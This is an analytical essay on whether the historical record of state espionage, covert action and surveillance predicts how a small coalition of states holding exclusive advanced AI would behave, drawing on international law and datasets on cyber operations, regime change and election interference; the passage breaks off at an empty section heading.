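# Whether espionage norms make surveillance records a poor guide to AI club conduct

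## What is the dispute, and what would settle it?

An AI club is a small group of states that keeps the most capable AI to itself, either by agreement or by controlling who gets access. The idea has drawn attention because many people in governments and AI companies expect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do enough economic, scientific and military work to change the balance of power between states. A group that alone held such systems would have an exclusive capability, which is a means of knowing or acting that other states cannot yet match.

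Critics cite the history of surveillance to predict that a club would abuse that position. For decades a few great powers, chiefly the United States and its closest intelligence partners, collected foreign communications on a scale that most states could not match or restrain. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the targets included friendly governments. Defenders of AI clubs reply that spying is an ordinary part of statecraft and that states rarely use what they learn for conquest or coercion (using threats or harm to make another state do what it would otherwise refuse). They therefore think this history is a poor guide to how a club would act if its members had agreed to rules.

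Both sides are making a forecast, which needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to reason about a new one. They disagree about whether the surveillance record belongs in that set.

### Who would be in the club

Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the most dangerous AI development everywhere, including in those two countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models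 together, without the United States or China. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, offered an alternative to all three in June 2026, when he called for an AI cooperation organisation open to every country (Quartz, 2026).

Amodei's coalition fits the definition of an AI club most closely. He thinks a country three years behind its rival in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War, and he wants democracies to be the ones ahead. He proposes that membership start with ideologically aligned democracies and widen to states that meet the coalition's standards, ideally to the whole world. Until then, he thinks the coalition should make the disadvantages of staying outside clear. As part of mutual defence, members would share "AI-driven intelligence collection". The coalition would then be doing the same work as past intelligence powers with better tools, so their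 record is more than an analogy for that part of its conduct.

The proposal reached heads of government on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged a US-led coalition to shape AI rules and standards, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), which relies on two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. Amodei's terms included structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). PYMNTS also lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the coalition's advocates, but Constantin reports that he asked for an international testing forum, which is a different proposal. President Trump and senior officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards,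 according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Nobody made a binding commitment, but control over access can produce a club without a treaty. The United States had just blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

Scher and colleagues' plan fits the definition only in part. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to build a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models already in public use exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated total of about 4 × 10^24. The United States and China would have to stop such runs along with everyone else. *The Coalition* (2025), from the same institute as the plan,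 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that nuclear nonproliferation keeps a dangerous technology away from rogue actors, while this agreement would keep superpowers from developing it too. The two leading states would still have advantages over the others, since they would hold the first seats on the executive council and much of the power to find and stop violators. Part of that power would come from their own intelligence agencies, which would help locate the world's AI chips. Arms control has a related practice, long known as national technical means, in which a state uses its own satellites and sensors to check whether others keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan opens some pathways to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

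The middle-power partnership would restrict its membership and aim to reach the frontier, but it might never have a capability that Washington and Beijing lacked. The proposal's 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. They fear that states controlling frontier AI could copy the sensitive data that foreigners send to their models, or threaten to degrade or cut off the service, which is close to what critics of AI clubs predict. They also observe in a note that a group whose members have differing interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold its models from everyone else. If that is right, a club's size and the variety of its members affect its conduct, so one forecast will not fit all AI clubs.

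### The guest-list objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei also called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities in three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea.

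The state-owned newspaper China Daily responded in a 14 September editorial that coordination among the three men's companies sounded like "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported this remark and the newspaper's complaint that a global safety framework without China is not quite global. The editorial said the companies aimed to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors keen, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Another state outlet, the Global Times, spoke of a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

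The line was aimed at three companies, so one should not quote it as a verdict on a club of states. Taken literally, it is also odd, because people would usually praise an admissions committee for fairness if it fixed its rules before seeing any names. The complaint has force only if the people who wrote the rules already knew whom the rules would keep out, which is partly true. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes its third step as American coordination with China on AI safety while export controls stay in place, so China would join the safety talks without getting access to the chips.

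China Daily has an obvious interest in the matter, but people with no stake in Chinese AI make a similar argument. Replying to Amodei's June essay, Ryan argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that rules are legitimate only if those who must comply with them had some part in shaping them, and that verification requires seeing the places where the risks are, not just friendly territory. He prefers the nuclear precedent, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors covered rivals as well as friends. Beijing's position is that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The useful part of the objection for the surveillance dispute is the question of who agreed to the defender's "agreed rules."

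### One break-in, several names

Much of the disagreement about the surveillance record comes from people using terms loosely. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the intelligence service of one state, Arden, breaks into the computer network of the main port in neighbouring Belmar.

The intruders first copy shipping schedules and the port director's letters. This is espionage, the secret collection of information that another state wants to protect. It is also cyber exploitation, because they broke into a network to copy the information. They then use a relay in the port to record radio traffic between the harbour and Belmar's navy. Espionage by intercepting communications and other electronic signals is called signals intelligence. A month later, Arden anonymously sends some of the letters to a newspaper, hoping to bring down Belmar's transport minister before an election. This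 is covert action, secret activity meant to change events abroad rather than collect information. If the intruders wipe the software that runs the cranes, they have carried out a cyberattack, which means breaking in to disrupt or destroy. If Arden's ambassador quietly mentions that the cranes will stop unless Belmar cancels a defence agreement, that is coercion.

Arden used the same access throughout, and only its decisions changed. A technician in Belmar who found the intruders in the first week could not have told which decision would come next. The critic can therefore fairly say that the capability to collect information is often most of the capability to do harm. The defender can fairly reply that a thousand cases of copied letters are evidence about copying letters, and that counting them as evidence of coercion assumes what needs to be shown.

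"Abuse" needs the same care, because writers use it for three things. The first is breaking the holder's own rules, as when an Arden officer searches the port's files for news of his former wife. The second is breaking a promise to others, as Arden would if it undertook to stay out of Belmar's civilian networks and then went in. Whether ordinary spying breaks a promise to anyone depends on what international law requires, which lawyers dispute. The third is coercion, such as the ambassador's threat. A president can approve a threat that satisfies every domestic rule, and the officer's snooping does nothing to Belmar as a state. A critic who documents hundreds of officers breaking internal rules has therefore shown much about discipline inside agencies but very little about whether an AI club would threaten its neighbours.

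### The two arguments

With the terms fixed, the critic's argument runs as follows.

C1. Some great powers have held an exclusive capability in surveillance.

C2. They faced no effective outside check, meaning that no body or state independent of them could both see how they used the capability and stop or penalise misuse.

C3. They abused it.

C4. They abused it because it was exclusive and because nobody outside could check them.

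C5. An AI club would hold an exclusive capability without an outside check.

C6. So an AI club would probably abuse its capability.

The defender's argument has a different shape.

D1. The spying in the record broke no rule that states had accepted towards one another.

D2. It rarely led to coercion or conquest.

D3. An AI club would act under rules that its members had agreed.

D4. How states behave where no accepted rule restrains them is a poor guide to how they behave under rules they have accepted.

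D5. So the surveillance record shows little about how an AI club would behave.

Critics tend to leave C4, the claim about causes, unstated, but the forecast depends on it. Without it, C1 to C3 show only that some powerful states were good at intercepting communications and behaved badly, and the bad behaviour might have come from the Cold War, a particular president or weak management. Critics also need to define abuse in C3, and C6 can then forecast abuse only in that sense. C5 depends on the club's design. An outside check is hard to picture in Amodei's coalition, because each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but another club could have one.

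The guest-list objection targets premise D3 of the defender's argument. Rules that members agree among themselves may protect members from one another without committing them to anything toward outsiders, whom the critic worries about. Amodei's draft conditions, for example, would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, but those safeguards mostly protect a state's own citizens. A defender who wants D3 to reassure Belmar has to show that the club would owe Belmar something.

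A further and, I think, more serious difficulty is that the argument for D5 does not depend on D2.

The conclusion follows, if at all, from D1, D3 and D4. D2 is there to reassure the reader, but the defender's reply also counts against it. If spying is a poor guide to conduct under agreed rules, then its mild consequences are a poor guide too. The defender can keep D5, but then history is not evidence for or against the club, and confidence in the club must come from somewhere else. If the defender instead uses the mild record as evidence, the critic may bring in the rest of the record.

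A more careful defender might say that only part of the record applies to an AI club, because whatever restrained intelligence powers would also restrain the club, while whatever tempted them would not tempt it. That position is coherent, but the defender has to explain what restrained those powers and what tempted them. The critic has to explain the same things, since the agencies that tapped friendly governments mostly did not go on to blackmail them.

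### When a difference matters

Philosophers of science have long studied this kind of problem, because scientists often reason from a case they know to one they do not. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse separated the similarities between two cases from the causal relations within each. A long list of similarities proves little unless the shared features are causally linked to the outcome in the known case. Even then, the argument fails if the two cases differ in something essential to that link. Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), where he requires the arguer to state how the shared features and the outcome are connected in the known case, and to have some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one. An argument that meets these requirements makes its conclusion plausible enough to consider seriously, but does not show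 that it is highly probable.

The relevant point in their work is that a difference breaks an analogy only if it bears on what caused the outcome. No one rejects a drug trial in rats because rats have tails. But if rats lack the enzyme that turns the drug into a poison in people, the trial can't show that the drug is safe for people.

The difference that defenders stress most is the presence of rules. Under the test, whether this difference breaks the critic's analogy depends on why states spied. If they spied because everyone regarded spying as permitted, an agreed prohibition would remove the cause, and the analogy fails. If they spied because nobody could catch them, the analogy holds, since a club that nobody could observe would be in the same position whatever it had signed. C4 and D4 thus rest on rival explanations of the same events.

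The surveillance record also contains both misuse and restraint, and a difference between espionage and AI clubs can make the record a poor guide to one but not the other. Suppose governments seldom used stolen secrets as threats because a threat would have revealed how they got the secret. An AI club that threatened to withdraw a service everyone knew about would have no source to protect, so the restraint would not carry over, though the temptation might.

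The same test applies to the rival comparisons in the proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute likens its proposed agreement to defensive alliances between enemies, such as that of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union against Germany, and concedes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. If fear of a common danger caused the cooperation, the comparison would no longer fit a club that kept its capability after the fear had faded.

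The best evidence would come from cases where states had accepted a rule against some form of spying but could still break it secretly, because these would show whether a rule changes behavior when capability stays the same. If states mostly complied, that would support D4; if they kept spying as before, that would support C4. More examples of spying that no rule forbade, however shocking, would not help decide between the two explanations. The cases that could are scarce, and successful secret breaches go uncounted, so even a strong record of apparent compliance should change a forecast only to a limited extent.

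## Do states accept each other's spying?

Lawyers have argued since at least the 1960s about the defender's premise D1, that the spying in the record broke no accepted rule. No treaty deals with peacetime espionage by name, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, could have ruled on the question in 1980 but avoided it. Whether spying breaks a rule depends a good deal on where the spy is.

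### The offence is the trespass

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that customary international law does not prohibit espionage as such. Customary law is the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as law. The manual also says that a state's methods of spying can still be unlawful, and that a state cannot make an unlawful operation lawful by calling it espionage.

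Suppose Arden wants pictures of Belmar's port. It may take as many as it likes by satellite. But if it sends a military plane into Belmar's airspace without permission, it breaks the law, whether or not the plane carries a camera.

Terry, in *The Riddle of the Sands*, goes through the usual methods one at a time and finds that general rules already forbid most of them. An agent of Arden who steals papers or bribes an official in Belmar exercises Arden's governmental power on Belmar's soil. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows diplomats to gather information only by lawful means, so an embassy may not be used to eavesdrop on its host. A ship loses its right to pass through another state's coastal waters if it collects information at the expense of that state's defence or security. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American reconnaissance flights had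 infringed Nicaragua's sovereignty. Terry concludes that lawyers who ask whether "espionage" is legal are mostly arguing about a word.

Both camps draw on the same judgment. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's independence. People who think spying is lawful take this to mean that states may do whatever no rule forbids. But the court also said that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. This largely settles the question for spies who cross borders, but it gives little guidance on spying done from home.

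States often collect signals intelligence from their own territory. When two people living in Uruguay complained that Germany had intercepted their calls from sites on German soil, the European Court of Human Rights found no proof that Germany had interfered with any foreign state's sovereignty. States may also listen from the high seas. Hacking is harder to classify. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that copying data out of a foreign network breaks no rule, however serious the loss, but that causing physical damage breaks one and disabling the system sometimes does. Other lawyers consider any uninvited entry into a computer on foreign soil a trespass. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected a special rule on sovereignty in cyberspace and recognised only the older ban on intervention in another state's affairs.

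D1 is therefore right about much of what Snowden disclosed and arguable about the hacking, but it is wrong about an important part, the targeting of diplomatic missions. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) reports that one leaked document listed 38 diplomatic missions and consular posts as American targets. Treaties make the premises, archives and official correspondence of such missions inviolable, so D1 can be defended there only if those rules have an exception.

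### Can a secret habit become law?

Many lawyers accept that some spying breaks general rules but argue that states have since created a customary exception through their conduct. A customary rule requires both state practice, meaning that states generally behave in a certain way, and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires the behaviour, which separates a legal rule from a habit.

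The case for an exception is better than it may sound. Custom comes from what states do, and states have always spied on one another, before and after they signed the UN Charter. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues that the drafters of the embassy convention knew spying was widespread and did not mention it, so reading the convention as a ban would be a notable change. Governments sometimes come close to saying the same. Poland's delegate told the Security Council in 1960 that such activities were unfortunately normal, and asked which country was entitled to cast the first stone. Barack Obama said in 2014 that American agencies would go on gathering information about other governments' intentions, as every other nation's services do.

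Navarrete and Buchan reply that a secret act can't count as state practice. Customary law forms when one state openly does something and others accept it or object. A state that objects persistently from the start can stay outside the rule. But states can't respond to an act they don't know about. The International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, gave secretly bugging an embassy as an example of an act that probably doesn't count. Laws that authorise spying abroad are public and do count. Under a Canadian statute of 2015, for example, a judge may approve surveillance overseas "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state". But only a modest number of states have passed such laws, and most of those states are liberal democracies.

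Opinio juris is harder still to find. A state caught spying would have to admit it and claim a right to do it. China denied involvement in the intrusion into Google's servers that came to light in 2010. Australia refused to comment in 2013 when Indonesia accused it of spying. The Soviet Union blamed bad visibility when its submarine ran aground in a restricted Swedish military zone in 1981. By answering this way, a state protects its secrets but gives up the claim that it had a right to spy.

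The United States came closest to claiming a right to spy in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Secretary of State Christian Herter admitted the flights and defended them as protection against surprise attack. Poland told the Security Council that a great power had just made breaking the law its official policy. The United States then renounced such flights, but it flew reconnaissance planes over Nicaragua two decades later. Herter himself told a Senate committee that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty", which goes further than most lawyers would.

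Julius Stone, a legal scholar writing in 1962, thought that governments keep quiet about spying because the subject is awkward and they see no use in discussing it. Navarrete and Buchan reply that awkwardness has not stopped states from defending surveillance from space and from the high seas, so their silence about other methods probably reflects doubts about whether those methods are legal. This is a good answer but not a conclusive one, since a government can defend its satellites without endangering an agent abroad. Still, a government could assert a general right to spy without admitting to any particular case, and governments have hardly ever done so. Navarrete and Buchan suggest a reason that is also relevant to exclusive capabilities. A state that claims a right under customary law grants the same right to every other state, and most states would rather not give stronger rivals a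 right to spy.

National courts disagree. When Canada's intelligence service asked for a warrant to operate abroad, the country's Federal Court rejected the argument that custom permits spying in a 2008 ruling. Germany's Constitutional Court called espionage "legally ambivalent", while the country's Federal Court of Justice reasoned that the law permitted it because nothing forbade it. On balance, Navarrete and Buchan, who reject a customary exception for spying, have the better case, since whoever claims an exception has to prove it and the evidence for this one is lacking.

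This weakens D4 as well as D1. The defender assumes that no accepted rule restrained the spies, but in some recorded cases states secretly broke general rules they had accepted and faced few consequences, as the critic expects would happen in a club. The defender can reply that states deliberately avoided accepting any rule that named spying. When they negotiated the modern law of the sea, Fiji proposed to list "any act of espionage" among the things a passing ship must not do, and the others settled on "any act aimed at collecting information". A club's charter could be more explicit, so narrower rules, such as those protecting UN premises or the 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial hacking, are a fairer test.

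### A right with limits

Lubin (2016), in *Espionage as a Sovereign Right under International Law and its Limits*, thinks both sides of the debate have spent too long on whether spying is lawful. In his view, a state's right to survive gives it a right to learn about threats to its survival. He calls this a liberty, which means that a state does no wrong by spying, but its target has no duty to let it succeed. The target may encrypt its letters, hunt for intruders and imprison them. This explains better than the rival theories why nearly every state employs spies and jails those of other states.

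Lubin also thinks spying keeps the peace, because leaders who know what their rivals can do are less likely to strike out of fear. Terry is unpersuaded. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and spying normally happens long before any attack. Much spying also targets other states' trade positions and peaceful foreign policy, where nobody's survival is at stake.

Lubin argues that a state abuses its right to spy when it does so for short-term economic or political gain and injures the wider international community. So even this generous account makes the permission depend partly on the purpose. A club that looked for a hidden weapons programme would be well within that right, but one that read Belmar's instructions to its trade negotiators might not be.

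### What toleration consists of

Governments tolerate a lot of spying, whatever its legal status. In a 2009 legal opinion cited by Navarrete and Buchan, the Swiss government observed that states do not generally respond to espionage with reprisals (retaliation that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the law first). It inferred that states regard spying as unfriendly rather than illegal.

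States often respond to spying by expelling diplomats. After the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, as a Russian spy in 2001, the United States ordered 50 Russian diplomats to leave. Canada expelled four in 2012 over a military officer accused of spying for Moscow. The expelled diplomats need not have been involved in the case, and the official reason is usually some variant of "activities incompatible with their diplomatic status". This seemingly mild response is weak evidence that the host sees no breach. The International Court of Justice said in 1980 that diplomatic law contains its own remedies for abuse, and expulsion is the main one.

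States are much harder on spies than on the governments they spy for. A German court sentenced an employee of the country's foreign intelligence service to eight years in prison for selling documents to the CIA, and some countries still have the death penalty for espionage. Terry notes that when citizens are arrested abroad as spies, their governments insist they are innocent, but no government has publicly objected to an arrest on the ground that international law allows spying.

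States sometimes trade prisoners accused of spying. A Soviet court sentenced Francis Gary Powers, the pilot of the U-2, to ten years, and in February 1962 Moscow exchanged him for Rudolf Abel, a Soviet intelligence officer in American custody. In 2010 the United States sent home ten Russian agents who had been living under cover and received four prisoners in return. Governments make these exchanges to get their people back. Some lawyers read them as a sign that states accept espionage, but governments also exchange hostages, and nobody concludes from this that they accept hostage-taking.

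Protests over spying tend to fade. Indonesia recalled its ambassador from Canberra in November 2013, after reports that Australia had tapped the president's phone, and sent him back the following May. In August 2014 the two governments signed an understanding that neither would use its intelligence resources, including surveillance, in ways that would harm the other's interests. They did not promise to stop collecting intelligence on each other. Perhaps neither would have believed such a promise, but it is striking that Indonesia, the aggrieved party, accepted a limit only on how intelligence is used.

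### Agreeing to be watched

In arms control, states have gone beyond tolerating surveillance and have agreed to allow it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, provided that each side would use its national technical means to check on the other. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's means or impede the checking through deliberate concealment. Later treaties on strategic weapons included similar arrangements.

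In Lubin's terms, a state with only a liberty to spy cannot complain if its target hides. The 1972 treaty went further by giving the target a duty not to hide the relevant weapons from satellites. This is the defender's best evidence that states can welcome observation when it serves a purpose they share.

However, the consent covered only observation to verify the treaty, by methods consistent with international law, so it did not extend to an agent in the defence ministry or a microphone in the embassy. Terry also argues that states would hardly need treaties to let inspectors into a country if everyone already had a right to such access.

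Both parties also had satellites. Until 1963 the Soviet Union and its allies maintained that spying from space was illegal, and in 1962 Moscow proposed a declaration against it. The Soviet Union came to accept the practice after launching its own spy satellites, which it described as scientific, so its objection lasted about as long as the American advantage. The 1972 bargain was between two states that could watch each other, and it gave nothing to the countries they photographed that had no means of photographing them back. An agreement like the one that Scher and colleagues propose, which would rely partly on national intelligence to find AI chips, could follow this model between Washington and Beijing, but it would need something more to claim the consent of other countries.

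### Collection and use

The defender's reassurance assumes that if states tolerate spying, it does little harm. Nearly all the evidence for toleration concerns collecting information. Most lawyers who discuss peacetime espionage exclude covert action from the start, so even if the argument from custom succeeded completely, it would not settle what a state may do with what it has learned.

Existing law treats spying differently from interference that coerces or does damage. In the judgment that condemned the flights over Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice also considered whether states had acquired a right to support rebels in other countries. It found several instances of such support but no such right, because the states involved had never claimed a general right to give it. Most of the Tallinn experts similarly accepted the copying of data but treated damage as a violation. Belmar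 may tolerate Arden's copying of the port director's letters, because its own service does the same, and still regard the threat to stop the cranes as an attack on its independence.

States can accept only the spying they know about. Navarrete and Buchan point out that a state's silence counts as consent only if it had reason and opportunity to object, and that the Snowden documents surprised governments that had long known in general that others spied on them. The use of stolen information is often harder to notice than its collection. A trade minister who finds a microphone knows she has been bugged. If the other side just seems well prepared, and she gives up more than she meant to, she may never connect the result with a stolen brief. Timor-Leste was unusual in learning of such spying, and accused Australia of bugging its government during talks over undersea oil and gas.

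Neither the custom argument nor the critic's rebuttal shows how often states used stolen secrets to make threats. States have not agreed to every use of stolen information, but that does not show that they suffered many harmful uses.

### States that cannot spy back

A state might tolerate spying because it accepts the practice or because it can do nothing about it. One explanation for muted protests is the principle of *tu quoque* ("you too"), which a 1999 US Defense Department memorandum summarised as meaning that a nation cannot complain about what it does itself. That would explain restraint between Washington and Moscow, but it explains less about restraint by a country whose agencies are unable to tap an American president's phone.

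The reactions to Snowden's disclosures give some idea of how such countries see the matter. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly in September 2013 that the American operations broke international law. Argentina, Bolivia, Uruguay and Venezuela joined Brazil in a formal note condemning them as a violation of sovereignty. Indonesia called extraterritorial surveillance unlawful, and the prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a country of about 100,000 people, said electronic espionage was illegal and violated diplomatic conventions. Cuba's foreign minister made a similar complaint on behalf of the Latin American and Caribbean states.

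Leaders with large intelligence services of their own mostly objected to American spying as a matter of manners as much as law. The German chancellor Angela Merkel, the French president François Hollande and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu each called it "unacceptable". Bernard Kouchner, a former French foreign minister, said that France eavesdropped too, but that the French were jealous because they lacked America's means.

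The pattern loosely fits the idea that a state's acceptance of spying depends on its ability to take part. China has a formidable intelligence service, yet Terry counts its government among those that called the American spying unlawful. Venezuela, Cuba and Bolivia had quarrels with Washington before Snowden. Brazil acknowledged in the same year that its own agents had followed foreign diplomats in Brasília a decade earlier. Navarrete and Buchan collected most of these protests to show that states object, and they did not count the governments that said nothing.

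The protests also achieved less than their wording suggested. Brazil and Germany took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where in November 2013 a committee approved a resolution on the right to privacy in the digital age. The resolution concerned the privacy of individuals and gave states no new protection for their secrets. Rousseff had demanded an apology and guarantees that the spying would never happen again. She called off a state visit to Washington that autumn but went to Washington in June 2015.

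A defender may say that Rousseff had got over the spying, and a critic may say that Brazil needed the United States more than it needed the apology. Her visit is consistent with both explanations. Governments that depend on a stronger power for trade, arms or intelligence have reasons to drop a complaint even if they don't accept the spying, and states that relied on an AI club for their most capable systems would have the same reasons.

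## How often has secret intelligence been turned into coercion or force?

The defender's premise D2 is that spying rarely led to coercion or conquest, and political scientists have counted some of the cases it covers. One group catalogued hacking operations between rival states and found that very few won anything from the target. Others have found a great many secret American attempts to replace foreign governments, and a great many American and Russian interventions in foreign elections. In each case, it matters whether intelligence made the harmful act possible or a spy agency merely carried it out.

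### A dozen concessions

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compile the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, in which each entry is an operation by one state against a rival. A single operation may involve thousands of separate break-ins. The researchers work from news and technical reports and leave out criminals. They record each operation's attacker, target, method, aim and severity, and whether the target made a concession by visibly changing its behaviour in the way the attacker wanted.

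*Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book, examined 192 cyber operations and found that 5.7 per cent had won a concession, according to a review of the same name (Newsome, 2018). A later Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which only 11, or 4 per cent, produced even a temporary political concession. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a further expansion of the data to 433 operations through 2020, which lowered the rate to 2.8 per cent.

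The share of operations that produced a concession fell from 5.7 per cent (11 of 192) to 2.8 per cent (12 of 433) only because the researchers found more operations. States may have given up trying to extract concessions this way. Or concessions may be so conspicuous that the researchers found nearly all of them at the start and have been adding quieter operations since.

The 433 operations were also mild, with none scoring above six on a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass death. Only 89 of the 272 operations in the earlier count provoked a hacking response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. Valeriano and Jensen think hacking sometimes replaces something worse. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, traffic-flooding attacks hit Turkish banks and government websites. They consider this much better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases.

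Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who spent a year as a scholar in residence at the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, offers an explanation in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019). He argues that most of what states do in cyberspace has little to do with force. They are competing to collect better information and use it to improve their position, as spies always have. In his view, no threat will stop a rival service from collecting, and hacking has little coercive value because its victims are surprisingly tolerant of it. He thinks states can deter attacks on critical infrastructure, however, because the response would be ferocious.

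This is good evidence that cyber conflict is unlike war, but the defender needs evidence that collecting information seldom leads to harm. Two of the five elements of Rovner's intelligence contest are secretly undermining a rival's morale, institutions and alliances, and disabling its capabilities through sabotage. He treats both as part of what intelligence services do. The dataset supports his account, since nearly four in ten operations went beyond copying information. Espionage makes up 61 per cent of the incidents, disruption such as flooding a website with traffic 28 per cent, and more serious damage 10.7 per cent. The real proportion that went beyond copying is presumably lower, because people notice a dead website sooner than a copied file.

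Newsome's more basic complaint about the concession rate is that most hackers were never trying to change anyone's behaviour. A spy who copies a missile design wants the design, and would rather the target didn't react. The 2.8 per cent is therefore the share of all operations that ended in a concession, and the success rate among real attempts at coercion must be higher. He also disputes some of the coding. In 2014 hackers demanded that Sony Pictures withdraw a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. Distributors and then Sony gave way, although the film later came out as a download. The book lists this as failed coercion because the outcome was not what North Korea intended.

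Two further features of the data limit its use for an AI club. First, most of the 11 concessions in the Cato paper followed long counterespionage operations by the United States, the most capable state, usually against China or Russia. All of them also involved pressure besides hacking, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Second, the dataset covers only rivals, which can usually retaliate. Brazil and Indonesia, whose complaints about surveillance achieved so little, were on friendly terms with the states that spied on them, and many of the countries outside an AI club would be in the same position.

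### Governments and elections

Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, searched archives and obtained newly declassified documents for her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She found 64 covert and 6 overt US attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989 (reported in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews with a reply from O'Rourke; Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021). In a separate review, Preble notes that the covert cases include assassination plots, coups, aid to armed dissidents and interference in elections.

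Only 25 of the 64 covert attempts put an American-backed government in power. Operations meant to overthrow hostile communist governments did worst. The United States began fifteen of them in 1949 and 1950 alone, and no operation of this kind succeeded until the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989. It still launched sixteen new covert attempts of all kinds in the last decade of the Cold War. O'Rourke argues that secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly reduces what leaders stand to lose, so they conclude that they might as well try. Rovner adds that leaders may attempt operations that are unlikely to succeed if they expect to escape blame.

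This supports part of C4, the critic's claim that powerful states misbehaved because they had an exclusive capability and nobody outside could check them. Leaders who expected nobody to hold them responsible took risks they would otherwise have refused. But it is weak evidence about the role of exclusivity, because the Soviet Union had secret services too and most of the American operations failed to stay secret.

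Even when an attempt failed, the targeted government was considerably more likely than others to enter a militarised dispute with the United States afterwards. Countries that the United States had targeted, successfully or not, were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years.

The intelligence that enabled these operations was mostly ordinary. A plotter has to know which colonels are unhappy and who could replace the president. Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers, points out that regime change therefore involves espionage in the target country, analysis of local conditions and secret diplomacy with possible replacements. Many countries' intelligence services can do this work, and nothing in the count shows that the attempts depended on surveillance that other states could not match.

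Interventions in elections were more numerous. In *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, Dov Levin (2016) counted 117 by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them American. He included only deliberate and costly attempts to help or hurt one side. He found that they affected 11.3 per cent of 937 competitive national elections. (This is lower than 117 divided by 937 because both powers intervened on opposite sides in seven elections, and four of the elections were not competitive by his criteria.) The assisted side gained about 3 per cent of the vote on average, which is often enough to change the winner.

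Levin searched for a second intervention wherever he found a first, and found only those seven. That weakens the usual excuse for such meddling, that the other side was doing it, and the idea that it was just a reflex of the Cold War. His update, *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025), also weakens the Cold War explanation. It runs to 2014 and has about 161 cases, 37.4 per cent more than before. Levin says in the Ralph Bunche Institute interview *Inside Jobs* that the rate rose to one election in eight.

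However, much of this has little to do with secret intelligence. More than a third of the original 117 interventions were overt, such as public threats to cut off aid. In the same interview, Levin calls these operations inside jobs, because foreign powers know too little about another country's voters to run a campaign there. They rely on the party they are helping for that knowledge, and usually stay out if it won't cooperate. So in most of the covert cases, the spy agency acted more as a funder than as an eavesdropper, and the intervention was linked to the intercepts only because the same agency handled both.

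The two counts also overlap because O'Rourke includes some election interference, so adding 64 to 117 would count some cases twice. Chile shows how one kind of intervention can turn into another. After the United States failed to stop the election of Salvador Allende in 1970, Richard Nixon ordered the head of the CIA to remove him, and several attempts to overthrow him followed.

### From mapping to wrecking

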